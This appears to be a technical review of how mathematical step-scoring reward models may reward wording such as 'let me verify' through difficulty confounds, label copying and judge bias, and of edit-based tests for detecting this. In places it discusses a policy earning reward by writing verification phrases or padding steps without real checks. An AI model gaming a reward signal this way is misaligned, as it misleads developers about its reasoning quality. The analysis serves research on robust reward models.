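A real scorer also reads the problem. If it could judge difficulty perfectly, the phrase would not improve its predictions. Suppose its estimate of difficulty is right for 80% of problems. The phrase then helps identify easy problems that look hard. Among solutions with the phrase to problems that look hard, the ratio of easy to hard problems is $0.2 \times 0.7$ to $0.8 \times 0.1$, so 64% of these solutions belong to easy problems and 58% are right. Without the phrase, the ratio is $0.2 \times 0.3$ to $0.8 \times 0.9$, and only 25% are right. The best possible scorer with this information therefore adds 0.34 for the phrase when a problem looks hard and 0.24 when it looks easy.

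| Share of problems whose difficulty the scorer judges correctly | Average bonus for the phrase |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.375 |
| 80% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 |

Judging difficulty this well is hard, because "difficulty" here means how often one particular policy solves the problem, and the problem's wording gives only indirect hints of that. The phrase takes almost no computation to detect, because it is the same few words wherever it appears. In the example, perfect knowledge of difficulty would lower the average training loss from 0.693 to 0.500. The phrase alone lowers it to 0.624, which is 36% of that improvement. Training is therefore likely to pick up the phrase early. The table gives the bonus for an ideal scorer, and a scorer that relies on the phrase because it is easy to detect could give it a larger bonus.

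Whether the scorer learns a bonus or a penalty for the phrase depends on how often the policy writes it on easy and hard problems. If the policy wrote the phrase in 10% of its solutions to easy problems and 70% of its solutions to hard ones, the success rates would be 27.5% with the phrase and 65% without it, and the scorer would learn a penalty as undeserved as the bonus.

Balancing the training data helps only if the developer balances right and wrong solutions within each problem. The example already has equal numbers of each overall, and the scorer still rewards the phrase. With equal numbers for every problem, difficulty would no longer predict the label, and neither would the phrase. Yuan and colleagues tried both kinds of balancing for their log-ratio scorer, though not to remove a preference for wording.

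Comparing solutions to the same problem still leaves other confounders. Zhang and colleagues collected their training solutions from models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. If the larger models were right more often and also wrote "let me verify" more often, the phrase would still predict success.

### Copied outcomes and rollouts

Giving every step the label of the finished solution carries the whole gap over to the step labels. In the example, steps with the phrase have an average label of 0.725, and so do the later steps of the same solutions. Because the scorer's input includes the earlier text, it can learn to raise the score of everything that follows the phrase. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points out that a copied outcome does not imply that the earlier steps were correct, so none of these labels has to be false. Copying also turns a thousand ten-step solutions into 10,000 labels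 with only 1,000 independent outcomes, so a rare phrase can correlate with success by chance more easily than it could with 10,000 independent labels.

Rollouts measure a prefix's success probability more precisely, but they do not remove a confounder. The average soft labels in the example are still 0.725 and 0.35. Hard labels happen to narrow the gap. With 8 rollouts, almost every prefix of an easy problem is labeled 1, but so are 83% of the prefixes of hard problems, and the averages become 0.98 and 0.87.

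Rollouts also add a correlation between phrases and the "correct" label, because they can succeed despite a flawed step. In the pencil example, "Let me check that product" helped more rollouts recover from the false multiplication, so a scorer meant to predict success should reward the phrase. But if a developer uses the same labels to train a scorer meant to judge validity, the scorer learns that false steps are more often "correct" when they contain the phrase.

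In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues showed how badly rollout labels can serve as labels of validity. They picked out the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The largest group, 259 solutions, came from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Three scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model located the error in very different shares of this group:

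| Training labels | Errors located |
|---|---|
| Rollouts (the Math-Shepherd data) | 1.2% |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 28.2% |
| Rollouts and a model judge, where they agreed | 56.0% |

The datasets differ in size and problems as well as in labels, but it is hard to explain a difference this large by size and problems alone. When the team checked solutions with right answers by hand, they found reasoning errors in a substantial share of them, and the share was larger for harder problems.

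In another of their results, a scorer seems to have learned how hard a problem is. The scorer trained on the team's own 860,000 rollout-labeled examples accepted 91% of the sound solutions to grade-school problems but only 41% of those to problems from OlympiadBench, a harder set. A scorer trained on a judge's labels for the same training solutions accepted 97% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. On hard problems, rollouts often fail even after a valid step, so training on them can teach a scorer to mark valid steps down. This doesn't happen with every set of rollouts, since the scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 94% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, though it located only 7% of the errors.

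Zhang and colleagues concluded that anyone who must use rollouts to label a step's validity should count the step as wrong only if all 8 rollouts fail. Every stricter threshold they tried gave a worse scorer. After they filtered the data by agreement with the judge, hard labels also worked clearly better than soft ones.

Their criticism of rollouts has held up, but success labels are still used. *R-PRM* (2025) repeats that rollouts introduce bias and noise, and regards the shortage of good step data as unsolved even with a judge's help. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes a line of work that still rewards steps by their predicted chance of success. Some newer work explicitly estimates success. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, for instance, calls its target a value and recommends updating the scorer as the policy changes. This clarifies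 what the labels mean, but a scorer that predicts success can still learn the bonus in the example.

### Judges and annotators

When a person or a model grades the steps, the wording of a step can change its label. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave judges two candidate answers and inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between them. Judges from the DeepSeek family chose the later answer more often. The team suspects that these models have seen many texts in which deliberation precedes a better final answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, showed a similar pattern.

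This is the closest evidence that judges reward careful-sounding prose, but the test used general preference data rather than step labels, and the phrase was not part of either answer. The test shows that deliberative phrases can change a judge's decision, but not whether a judge would accept a false calculation because "let me verify" appears next to it.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has since made the insertion part of a benchmark. It always puts the better answer first, so a judge swayed by the phrase will choose wrongly. There is also some evidence that better judges resist such cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more robust to every bias it tested when they reasoned before deciding. Those biases included preferences for longer answers and for majority opinions, but the paper did not test the inserted phrase.

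Human annotators can be biased too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of automated judges, cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. It also lists a bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty steps because the final result is right. PRM800K's annotators could see the correct final answer, so they may have made the same mistake. A phrase common in solutions with correct answers would then get undeserved positive labels even if the phrase itself didn't influence the annotators.

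Agreement between a judge and rollouts is a good safeguard when the two make unrelated mistakes. If a phrase pushes both in the same direction, filtering can make matters worse. Take the false step from the previous section, which gets a positive hard label 57% of the time without a verification phrase and 83% of the time with it. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes the step 30% of the time without the phrase and 40% with it, independently of the rollouts. The filter keeps the step when both labels are positive or both are negative. Among the kept copies without the phrase, the share with a positive label is

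$$\frac{0.57 \times 0.30}{0.57 \times 0.30 + 0.43 \times 0.70} \approx 0.36$$

With the phrase, the share is 0.77. The phrase raises the error rate of the judge by 10 points and of the rollouts by 26, but of the filtered labels by about 40. These numbers are invented, and Zhang and colleagues' filter compares the location of the first error in a solution, not single steps. Their results show that filtering removes many errors, but not whether it removes the errors that depend on wording.

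### The log-ratio reward

If training makes "let me verify" twice as likely at some point in a solution, the log-ratio reward for the phrase is

$$\beta \log \frac{2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \beta \ln 2$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, this comes to about 0.035. The policy gets the reward as soon as it writes the words, whether or not a check follows.

Training can raise the phrase's probability because the outcome loss favours whatever distinguishes successful solutions from failed ones. The loss depends only on the sum of the rewards in a solution, so moving 0.035 of reward from a correct calculation to the phrase leaves it unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine which of them should get the credit. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes such local credits as "weakly identified" and warns that they may reflect formatting or other spurious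 correlates of success.

A single phrase can earn only a limited amount of this credit, however. Since no probability can exceed 1, a phrase that the reference model already writes with probability $p$ can earn at most $\beta \ln(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.23 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.046 for $p = 0.4$. A whole solution needs a total reward of about 0.97 for a predicted success rate of 72.5%, so most of that reward has to come from other words. A bonus of 0.035 could still change which of two steps scores higher if their rewards are close.

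*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect log-ratio scorers to be especially sensitive to exact wording. It compares them with scorers that compute the reward from the model's internal representation of the text. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained on the same preference data. The log-ratio scorers did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

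The team's analysis of training explains the difference. Training raises an answer's log-ratio reward by making its particular words more probable, which may not help an answer that says the same thing in other words and may even lower its reward. The team also tested a competing explanation, that a log-ratio scorer does badly because it has to learn to write good answers to recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a route through a graph, their log-ratio scorer recognised 99.3% of the correct routes when comparing them with incorrect ones, but it could not write a single correct route.

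If this sensitivity to wording carries over to steps, a log-ratio scorer might reward "let me verify" and ignore "I'll go over this again". But Razin and colleagues scored complete answers rather than individual steps, and a scorer that is sensitive to wording does not necessarily favour verification phrases.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix instead of only on the whole solution. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 25.4 to 39.1 and accuracy in best-of-$N$ selection from 26.3% to 28.1%. Training on every prefix makes the placement of credit within a solution less arbitrary. It does not affect the difference between solutions, because in the worked example, prefixes that contain the phrase still succeed 72.5% of the time.

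### Wrong steps with high scores

A scorer can also rate wrong steps too highly in general, so that a small bonus for wording is enough to get one accepted. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the high share of positive labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive although only 14.2% of the solutions are right, because most wrong solutions contain many correct steps before the first error. A scorer with no evidence either way will therefore give a step about 0.73, well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

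Suppose a step contains a visible error, and the scorer lowers its score to 0.45. If the step also contains a phrase that is 1.5 times as common in positively labeled steps as in others, the phrase multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the score to 0.55, so the scorer accepts the step. A phrase can be this much more common in positively labeled steps even if the annotators make no mistakes, because a step that only announces a check would nearly always get a positive label. The scorer may then extend the association to steps in which the phrase accompanies a false calculation.

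Agrawal and colleagues measured how often scorers accept wrong steps on PRMBench. A language model inserted the errors in this benchmark and human annotators verified them, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. Zhang and colleagues had filtered their labels by requiring rollouts and a judge to agree, but the scorer they released still accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps, while rejecting 4.3% of the correct ones. GenPRM, a scorer that writes out its assessment, was less lenient. It accepted 26% of the wrong steps and rejected 48% of the correct ones.

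The team's method, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same prefix $h$, one correct ($s^{\text{pos}}$) and one wrong ($s^{\text{neg}}$), and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(R(h, s^{\text{pos}}) - R(h, s^{\text{neg}})\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team used later steps in a solution as wrong continuations of earlier prefixes, because a step can be true and still come too soon. This gave about 220,000 pairs. They then discarded pairs that the existing scorer ranked incorrectly and trained on the rest from easy to hard.

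| Training of the 7-billion-parameter scorer | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Zhang and colleagues' | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Separate loss for each step, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM: pair loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% |

These figures do not support imbalance as the main cause. Zhang and colleagues trained their scorer on their own filtered data, not on PRM800K. The training pairs contain one correct step for every wrong one, but with the ordinary loss this balance lowered the acceptance of wrong steps by only about 2 points. The pair loss lowered it more, and combining the pair loss with the larger dataset lowered it the most.

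Results were less favourable on ProcessBench, which uses errors that models made on their own. After three rounds of PRISM training, the scorer located more of the errors in OlympiadBench solutions (58.5% instead of 54.6%) but accepted fewer of the sound solutions (72.6% instead of 85.5%). Much of the gain in locating errors came from the scorer being stricter. F1, which combines the two measures, rose by 0.6 points on grade-school problems and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the other three sets.

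Agrawal and colleagues defend that exchange with a simple model of best-of-$N$ selection. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of solutions is right, and the scorer passes all of these along with a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of the selected solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If half of the solutions are right and the scorer passes half of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed 67%. If it passes only a quarter of the wrong ones, the limit rises to 80%. A scorer whose only errors are rejecting right solutions has no such limit, because with enough candidates some right solution will pass. With few candidates, though, these errors also lower accuracy.

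The team reports that PRISM improved guided search by up to 22% and best-of-$N$ selection by up to 33%. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 42.5% accuracy on grade-school problems when trained with PRISM as the reward, compared with 31.2% when trained with the unmodified scorer. On competition problems, PRISM led to higher accuracy on one set (9.6% compared with 3.6%) but lower accuracy on OlympiadBench (4.0% compared with 5.0%). The team gives no accuracy for the policy before training, so these accuracy figures only compare the two scorers.

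None of these experiments varies the wording of a step while keeping its content fixed. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the high scores to fluent, plausible text, but their results would look much the same if the scorer missed subtle errors.

Pairs with a shared prefix should still weaken a phrase bonus that comes from difficulty. Both steps belong to the same problem, so in the worked example the phrase is as likely to appear in the wrong step as in the right one, and its effects on training cancel. Two details of PRISM work against this. The team's procedure discards any pair in which a scorer prefers the wrong step because of a phrase. It also uses later steps as wrong continuations, which could teach the scorer to penalise verification phrases if checks tend to come late in a solution.

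### Wording as a common cause

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ its label, and $Z$ a feature of the wording that has nothing to do with correctness, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step. The graph has three arrows:

- $X \to Y$, because correct reasoning should get a better label.
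- $Z \to X$, because habits of wording shape the reasoning that the policy writes.
- $Z \to Y$, because annotators or automatic labelers prefer certain wording.

The arrows from $Z$ to $X$ and from $Z$ to $Y$ form a "backdoor path", $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, which makes the reasoning and the label correlate beyond any effect the reasoning has on the label. Song and colleagues use this graph to explain scores like the 0.973 that one scorer gave to a step requiring $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5.

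When a judge falls for careful-sounding prose, the wording of a step directly affects its label. Wording has no direct effect when the label is copied from the final outcome, because the program that determines the outcome only compares the final answer with the known one. The phrase and the label are still correlated in that case because the difficulty of the problem influences both. A better judge would help with the correlation caused by wording, but not with the one caused by difficulty.

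*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph that fits the second kind better. The task is to diagnose patients from clinical notes when certain caregivers see certain kinds of patient. The patient's condition determines the note's medical content, and that content and the caregiver's style together determine the text. Style correlates with the condition without influencing it, and the correlation may differ in another hospital.

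The graph also shows the necessary assumptions. The medical content must be recoverable from the text. To estimate how another caregiver would have written the same note, Feder and colleagues also need background records that account for whatever influences both the choice of caregiver and the text, and each style must occur with each kind of background. For a step scorer, the background records would have to include at least how often the policy solves each problem and which model wrote each solution. The worked example meets the requirement that each style occur with each background, since 50 solutions to hard problems contain the phrase and 150 solutions to easy ones lack it. If the policy wrote the phrase in every solution to an easy problem and in none to a hard one, no analysis of those solutions could separate the phrase from difficulty.

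Song and colleagues go on to a much stronger claim, that the scorer learns to detect the wording instead of judging the reasoning. They split the scorer's target into two cases, with and without the feature:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z{=}1]\,P(Z{=}1 \mid X) + \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z{=}0]\,P(Z{=}0 \mid X)$$

They argue that if labels are positive far more often with the feature than without it, the first expectation is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. Then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \approx P(Z{=}1 \mid X)$, the probability that the feature is present.

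The second-to-last step of this argument is invalid, although the last step is valid. Labels that are positive 10% of the time with a phrase and 1% of the time without it differ by a factor of ten, but both rates are far from 1. In the worked example, a scorer using only the probability of the phrase would give $0.35 + 0.375\,P(Z{=}1 \mid X)$, so even then the phrase accounts for only part of the score. Averages over all texts are also a poor guide to any particular text. For an easy problem, both expectations are 0.8, so the phrase makes no difference. The conclusion holds only if the wording almost determines the label, regardless of the reasoning.

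The formula also works only if $X$ means the reasoning apart from its wording, much like the medical content in Feder and colleagues' graph. If $X$ is the full text, it either contains the phrase or does not, so one of the two cases describes a text that cannot exist. The formula that Song and colleagues use to correct scores, which averages over both values of $Z$, depends on the same separation of reasoning from wording.

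Actual scorers clearly respond to more than phrases. On the four parts of ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues' filtered 7-billion-parameter scorer located the first error in 55% to 72% of the faulty solutions and accepted 83% to 96% of the sound ones. It could hardly have done this by responding only to phrases such as "let me verify". If such a scorer does reward the phrase, it adds an amount to a score that also depends on the mathematics.

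## Testing a scorer by editing the text

To measure how much a phrase adds to a solution's score, an experimenter rewords finished solutions without changing their correctness and scores them again. The experimenter only needs to run the scorer, not see its training data or internal workings.

### Choosing the phrases

The experimenter first needs candidate phrases, which can come from ranking all short word sequences by how much higher the scorer rates steps that contain them. The ranking should compare only steps from the same problem with the same validity label, since it will otherwise favour phrases typical of easy problems or correct steps. It should also use only half of the problems, leaving the other half for the editing experiment. Among 10,000 sequences that have no effect, about 500 will pass a 5% significance test by chance, and a second test on the held-out problems will remove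 most of them.

A phrase's high rank shows that it is associated with high scores, but not that it causes them. "Hence" may rank high only because it tends to follow careful algebra. The ranking can also miss a phrase that the scorer favours. If the policy mostly writes "let me verify" when it is struggling, low scores for the surrounding mathematics can hide the bonus the phrase receives. It therefore makes sense to add verification phrases to the test by hand, whatever their rank.

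### Making the edits

Deleting a phrase shows what it contributes where the policy already writes it, which matters for selecting solutions. Inserting it shows what a policy could gain by writing it elsewhere, which matters for training. In both cases the rest of the solution should stay fixed, because resampling it would add the effect of whatever the policy writes next. A paraphrase tests whether the scorer responds to particular words or to their meaning. Neutral filler of the same length tests whether it responds to extra text of any kind. On the first two steps of the pencil solution, the edits look like this:

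| Edit | Right step | False step | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | 4 × 2 = 6 euros. | – |
| Phrase | Let me verify: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | Let me verify: 4 × 2 = 6 euros. | stay the same |
| Paraphrase | Going over this: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | Going over this: 4 × 2 = 6 euros. | stay the same |
| Filler | The next line: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | The next line: 4 × 2 = 6 euros. | stay the same |
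| Changed result | 12 ÷ 3 = 5 packs. | 4 × 2 = 8 euros. | fall for the first, rise for the second |

If the phrase and the paraphrase raise the score but the filler does not, the scorer is probably responding to the claim that something was checked. If only the original phrase raises it, the scorer is responding to the exact words. If all three raise it equally, the choice of words hardly matters. The last column applies to a scorer of validity. For a scorer of success, unless the solution is already complete, the experimenter also has to use rollouts to estimate whether the phrase changes the policy's chance of success.

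The filler control matters because some scorers give longer steps higher scores. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily, and the longer versions scored higher although their meaning was the same. Not every scorer does this. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording ordinary text barely changed the scores from two open scorers. The experimenter therefore has to run the filler control on the scorer being tested, using filler that takes the same form as the phrase, so a phrase that is a separate step needs filler that is also a separate step.

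False steps belong in the test because sound steps often score close to 1, which leaves their scores little room to rise. The phrase that lifted a doubtful step from 0.45 to 0.55 in the earlier example would lift a sound one only from 0.98 to 0.987, a change that is easy to overlook. A test on sound steps alone would also miss the harmful case, in which the phrase raises the score of a false step.

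### Checking that correctness is unchanged

Small edits can change the mathematics, so people have to check them. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) gives a workable procedure. Three annotators read 500 edited solutions without knowing the scores or the kind of edit. They judged whether the final answer was the same and whether the edit had introduced an error, and a majority vote settled disagreements. They rejected 1.1% of the solutions with added confidence markers such as "clearly", 3.6% of those with added steps, and 11.3% of those with reordered steps. Agreement between the annotators was good (0.82 after correction for chance).

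The experimenter should choose the solutions to check without looking at their scores. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check every pair of original and edited solutions, but people inspected only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. People can then find faulty edits only among the large score changes, while faulty edits that barely moved the score stay in the results. This can make a scorer look more stable than it is.

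### Measuring the change

Shihab and colleagues use three measures. Let $S(x)$ be the aggregated score of solution $x$, $\tilde{x}$ the edited version, and $Y$ a label that is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. For $n$ solutions, the mean score change and the fall in correlation are

$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[S(\tilde{x}_j) - S(x_j)\right] \qquad\qquad \Delta\rho = \rho\left(S(x), Y\right) - \rho\left(S(\tilde{x}), Y\right)$$

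where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The third measure is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, that is, for which $S(\tilde{x}) > 1.1\,S(x)$.

Each measure can miss an effect that another detects. Suppose two correct solutions score 0.8 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.4 and 0.3. If an edit adds 0.1 to all four scores, the mean change is 0.1, every score rises by more than 10%, and the correlation between score and correctness stays at 0.97. If the edit instead adds 0.2 to only the wrong solutions' scores, the mean change is still 0.1, but only half of the scores rise by more than 10%, and the correlation falls to 0.89.

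The 10% rule is relative, so low scores meet it easily. An increase from 0.02 to 0.03 counts, although it will rarely affect a decision. A score that starts above 0.91 can never meet the rule because the maximum is 1. Random fluctuation will also push some scores up by 10%. The experimenter should therefore also report the share of scores that fall by 10%, along with the shares that rise and fall for the filler.

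Correlation is less informative about phrases than it looks. Suppose that an edit adds an amount $\eta$ to the score that is unrelated to both the original score and correctness. The covariance of score and correctness stays the same, but the variance of the score grows from $\sigma_S^2$ to $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$, so the new correlation is

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}}$$

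Suppose that half of the solutions contain a phrase, regardless of whether they are right, and that the phrase adds 0.1 to a solution's score. This increases the variance of the scores by $0.1^2/4 = 0.0025$. If the scores originally have a standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation of 0.434 drops only to 0.421. Yet the phrase can reverse the choice between any two solutions whose original scores differ by less than 0.1. If the experimenter instead adds the phrase to every solution, all the scores rise by 0.1 and the correlation does not change.

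A more direct measure uses pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The experimenter adds the phrase to the wrong solution only and counts how often this raises its score above the right one's, then repeats the test with the filler. For any of these measures, the experimenter should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole problems, because solutions to the same problem are not independent.

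### Edits that should change the score

A scorer that gave every solution 0.7 would pass all the tests so far. The scores from RLHFlow, one of the open models in EST-PRM, had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness before any edit, so it had little ability to judge solutions. Yet it had what looks like the best result of the five, because each edit raised its score by more than 10% in fewer than 3% of solutions.

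The remedy is to pair the harmless edits with harmful ones and require the harmful ones to lower the score. Tiwari and colleagues tried several harmful edits on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, released by Zhang and colleagues, and on Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the probability of success. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched it lowered the mean score by 0.85 for the Qwen scorer and 0.45 for the Skywork scorer. Adding an unfounded assumption to a step lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively.

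The gap between the two scorers is partly due to which step scores the team used. They took the minimum for the Qwen scorer, which a single bad step can lower, and the last step's score for the Skywork scorer, which may have recovered by then. A small drop may even be correct, because a false assumption hardly affects the chance of success if the solution never uses it and still reaches the right answer. A third edit paired each solution with an unrelated question, but the averages in the team's summary table contradict their account of which scorer detected the mismatch. A harmful edit is most useful when it has only one reasonable effect on the score, like the changed arithmetic in the pencil example.

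### EST-PRM

Shihab and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on label-preserving edits to reasoning. They took 400 problems from MATH-500, 400 from GSM8K (grade-school problems) and 200 from PRMBench. Llama-3-70B wrote five solutions to each of the 1,000 problems. In half of the solutions, the team had the same model introduce an error near the middle and carry it through to a wrong answer without changing the style. A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. The team then removed unreadable and invalid cases, which left 4,687 solutions.

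The team made three kinds of edit:

- **Added steps** restate or claim to verify earlier work. The templates begin "Let me restate what we have so far", "To summarise the progress so far" or "Before continuing, I'll verify the current state", and a paraphrase of earlier steps follows.
- **Reordering** reverses the steps, or moves the step with the highest score to the front or the back. A step that defines a variable may not move behind a step that uses it.
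- **Confidence markers** go in front of every step. The program draws them at random from "Clearly", "Obviously", "Trivially", "By definition", "It is immediate that", "By a well-known result" and "Without loss of generality".

They then ran five step scorers, whose step scores they averaged, and a general language model prompted to judge the whole solution. Each cell in the last three columns gives the fall in correlation, then the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

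| Scorer | Correlation before | Added steps | Reordering | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
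| Prompted Llama-3-8B | 0.340 | 0.010; – | 0.014; – | 0.006; – |

The first two kinds of edit had large effects on some scorers. Reordering reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness by about 40%, and added steps reduced the Qwen scorer's by about 20%. The prompted model's correlation fell little in any of the tests, though it started lower than that of four of the five scorers.

These results come from a single preprint, which contains some mistakes. It supports its statements about spurious features and position signals in reward models by citing two works about how models forget earlier tasks during further training. People checked only 500 solutions, so if the 11.3% rejection rate is typical, about one in nine of the unchecked reordered solutions has broken reasoning. Some of the effect of reordering may therefore come from scorers responding correctly to worse solutions.

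The confidence markers come closest to a test of wording, and they changed the correlation only slightly for every scorer. For Math-Shepherd, their effect was no larger than that of neutral filler, which lowered the correlation by 0.012. Shihab and colleagues call the filler result statistically insignificant, but the interval given by their ±0.005 margin excludes zero.

The shares in the last column are harder to interpret. The Qwen scorer's 13.9% could reflect a preference for confident prose, the effect of extra words, or ordinary fluctuation. The team reports neither the share of scores that fell nor a filler result for this scorer, so these explanations cannot be separated. They give the mean change only for Math-Shepherd, where markers lowered the score by 0.003. "By definition" and "Without loss of generality" also make claims that are false in front of many steps, so a strict scorer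 could reasonably mark those steps down. The small fall in correlation does not rule out a bonus for markers, because the team added them to every solution and an equal bonus for each would leave the correlation unchanged.

EST-PRM provides even less evidence about "let me verify". Its confidence markers express certainty rather than announce a check. The only verification phrase is in one of the three templates for added steps, and the published figures combine all three, so they don't show that phrase's separate effect.

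### The arithmetic of added steps

The effect of added steps on the mean follows a simple formula. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}_{\text{add}}$. If the original steps keep their scores, the total becomes $k\bar{r} + m\bar{r}_{\text{add}}$, and the mean changes by

$$\frac{k\bar{r} + m\bar{r}_{\text{add}}}{k+m} - \bar{r} = \frac{k\bar{r} + m\bar{r}_{\text{add}} - (k+m)\bar{r}}{k+m} = \frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}_{\text{add}} - \bar{r}\right)$$

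So the mean rises exactly when the added steps score higher than the solution's average. Take step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and add two checks that score 0.95 each:

| Aggregation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.767 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| Last step | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that one of the checks comes at the end. If solutions are ranked by their mean step score, a rival whose steps all score 0.75 would beat this solution before the edit and lose to it afterward. Every step score may still be right, with the fault lying in averaging the checks with the doubtful third step. With ten such checks, the mean would reach 0.871 and the third step's 0.3 would hardly show.

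The factor $m/(k+m)$ makes short solutions easier to inflate. Two steps added to a four-step solution make up a third of the new total, but only an eleventh if the solution had twenty steps. Consistent with this, Shihab and colleagues found that added steps lowered the Qwen scorer's correlation by 0.108 on the grade-school problems, which have the shortest solutions, compared with 0.089 overall.

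The formula leaves out any effect of the added checks on the scores of the original steps. If the original steps average $\bar{r}'$ after the edit, the full change in the mean is

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}_{\text{add}} - \bar{r}\right) + \frac{k}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}' - \bar{r}\right)$$

The first term comes from averaging, and the second shows whether the checks made the scorer more lenient towards the rest of the solution. EST-PRM reports only their sum, but an experimenter who keeps the individual step scores can report them separately.

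Averaging alone also doesn't explain why the correlation fell. If every solution had the same number of steps and every added step got the same score, the edit would multiply all the means by one constant and add a second constant, which leaves a correlation unchanged. The drop must come from differences between solutions in length, in the scores of the added steps, or in how the original scores shifted. In wrong solutions, the added steps may also restate the error, so a scorer that responds to the mathematics could score them differently from those in correct solutions.

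### Redundant steps in PRMBench

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the same edit affected scorers so differently. It starts from fully correct solutions in PRM800K. One of its nine categories tests for redundancy, meaning steps that could be removed without affecting the correctness of the solution. This category has 758 solutions with an average of 15 steps, two of them redundant. The benchmark counts redundant steps as errors, so a scorer does well if it gives them low scores and the other steps high ones.

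| Scorer | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7 billion parameters) | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| ReasonEval (7 billion parameters) | 25.1% | 6.0% |
| Average of 14 open scorers | 17.9% | 14.5% |

Most of these scorers hardly distinguish redundant steps from the rest. Math-Shepherd flags many redundant steps only because it flags nearly half of all steps in this category. The open scorers averaged 50.5 on a combined score where random guessing gets about 50, while human volunteers scored 80.2.

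The Qwen scorer accepted 96.5% of the redundant steps, so it probably gave high scores to many of the restatements in EST-PRM too. Those restatements would have raised the mean of any solution with a weak step, which would account for much of the 47.6%. Math-Shepherd gives redundant steps lower scores, and the added steps in EST-PRM lowered its mean score by 0.027. Adding a step cannot raise the minimum, so much of the Qwen scorer's inflation should disappear when solutions are scored by their minimum, as Tiwari and colleagues did with that scorer. Experimenters should therefore test a scorer with the aggregation rule its users apply.

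Whether accepting a redundant step is a mistake depends on what the scorer is for. Song, Su and colleagues penalise it because redundant steps waste computation and make the reasoning harder to follow. But as with the redundant check on the pencil packs, a high score for such a step is not by itself evidence of a spurious reward. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a redundant step raises the scores of the steps around it.

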